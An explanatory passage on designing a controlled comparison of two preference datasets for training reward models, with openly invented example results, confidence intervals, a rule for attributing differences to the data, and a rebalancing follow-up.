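The developer first removes any prompts that also appear in the tests, then draws a random sample from B the same size as A. The developer next chooses two language models from different families and gives each of the four combinations of dataset and language model the same tuning budget. Using the best settings for each combination, the developer trains five reward models from different random seeds, for 20 in all.

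To check that the tests work, they are also run on two versions of A with deliberately wrong labels. One has 30% of its labels swapped at random, and the other has 30% of its labels wrong in favour of the longer response. If the tests can't distinguish these versions from the original, finding no difference between A and B would be little evidence that the two datasets are alike.

Testers then run the same tests on all the reward models, using new prompts with responses from the policy the developer plans to train. Several people label each pair. The tests measure accuracy, average confidence minus accuracy, the success of an attack with a fixed search budget, and the share of rankings that change when testers make a harmless edit to one response, such as turning a paragraph into a list. Testers edit pairs that have a clear winner, and they also include some edits that add real errors.

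For the first language model, suppose harmless edits change 8.1, 9.0, 8.4, 9.3 and 8.7% of rankings in the five runs on A, and 11.6, 12.9, 12.1, 13.0 and 11.9% in the five on B. The averages are 8.7% and 12.3%. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the standard deviations between runs, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$3.6 \pm 2.3\,\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{5}} = 3.6 \pm 0.8$$

The full invented results, in percentage points, might look like this:

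| B minus A | First language model | Second language model | Due to the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.7 ± 1.2 | +0.3 ± 1.1 | No difference shown |
| Rankings changed by harmless edits | +3.6 ± 0.8 | +2.9 ± 1.0 | Yes |
| Successful attacks | +21 ± 9 | +6 ± 11 | Not established |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −6 ± 2 | +3 ± 2 | Depends on the language model |

The rule is to attribute a difference to the data only if the interval excludes zero for both language models, the difference has the same direction in both, and it exceeds a minimum that the developer set in advance, here 2 points. If A and B were equivalent, any given measure would meet the first two conditions by chance about 0.1% of the time, and at least one of the four measures would do so about 0.5% of the time. These figures assume that the two language models' results are independent, which isn't quite true because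 both models face the same test items. The developer should therefore also recalculate the intervals on random resamples of the items.

By this rule, B's data makes reward models less consistent, but the rule doesn't identify which part of the data is responsible. Suppose that when only one response in a pair has a list, that response wins 70% of the time in B but 52% in A. The developer can replace some of B's pairs with unused ones until the rate in B is also 52%, then train five more reward models. A second set of runs, with the same number of pairs replaced at random, shows how much replacement alone changes the result. If the 3.6-point difference nearly disappears only in the rebalanced version, the imbalance caused it. If the difference remains, the developer can have A's labellers relabel a sample of B's pairs and see whether training on the new labels removes it.

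To support a claim about policies, the developer also needs to train policies with the reward models from each dataset, using the same starting point and again several seeds. People then compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them.
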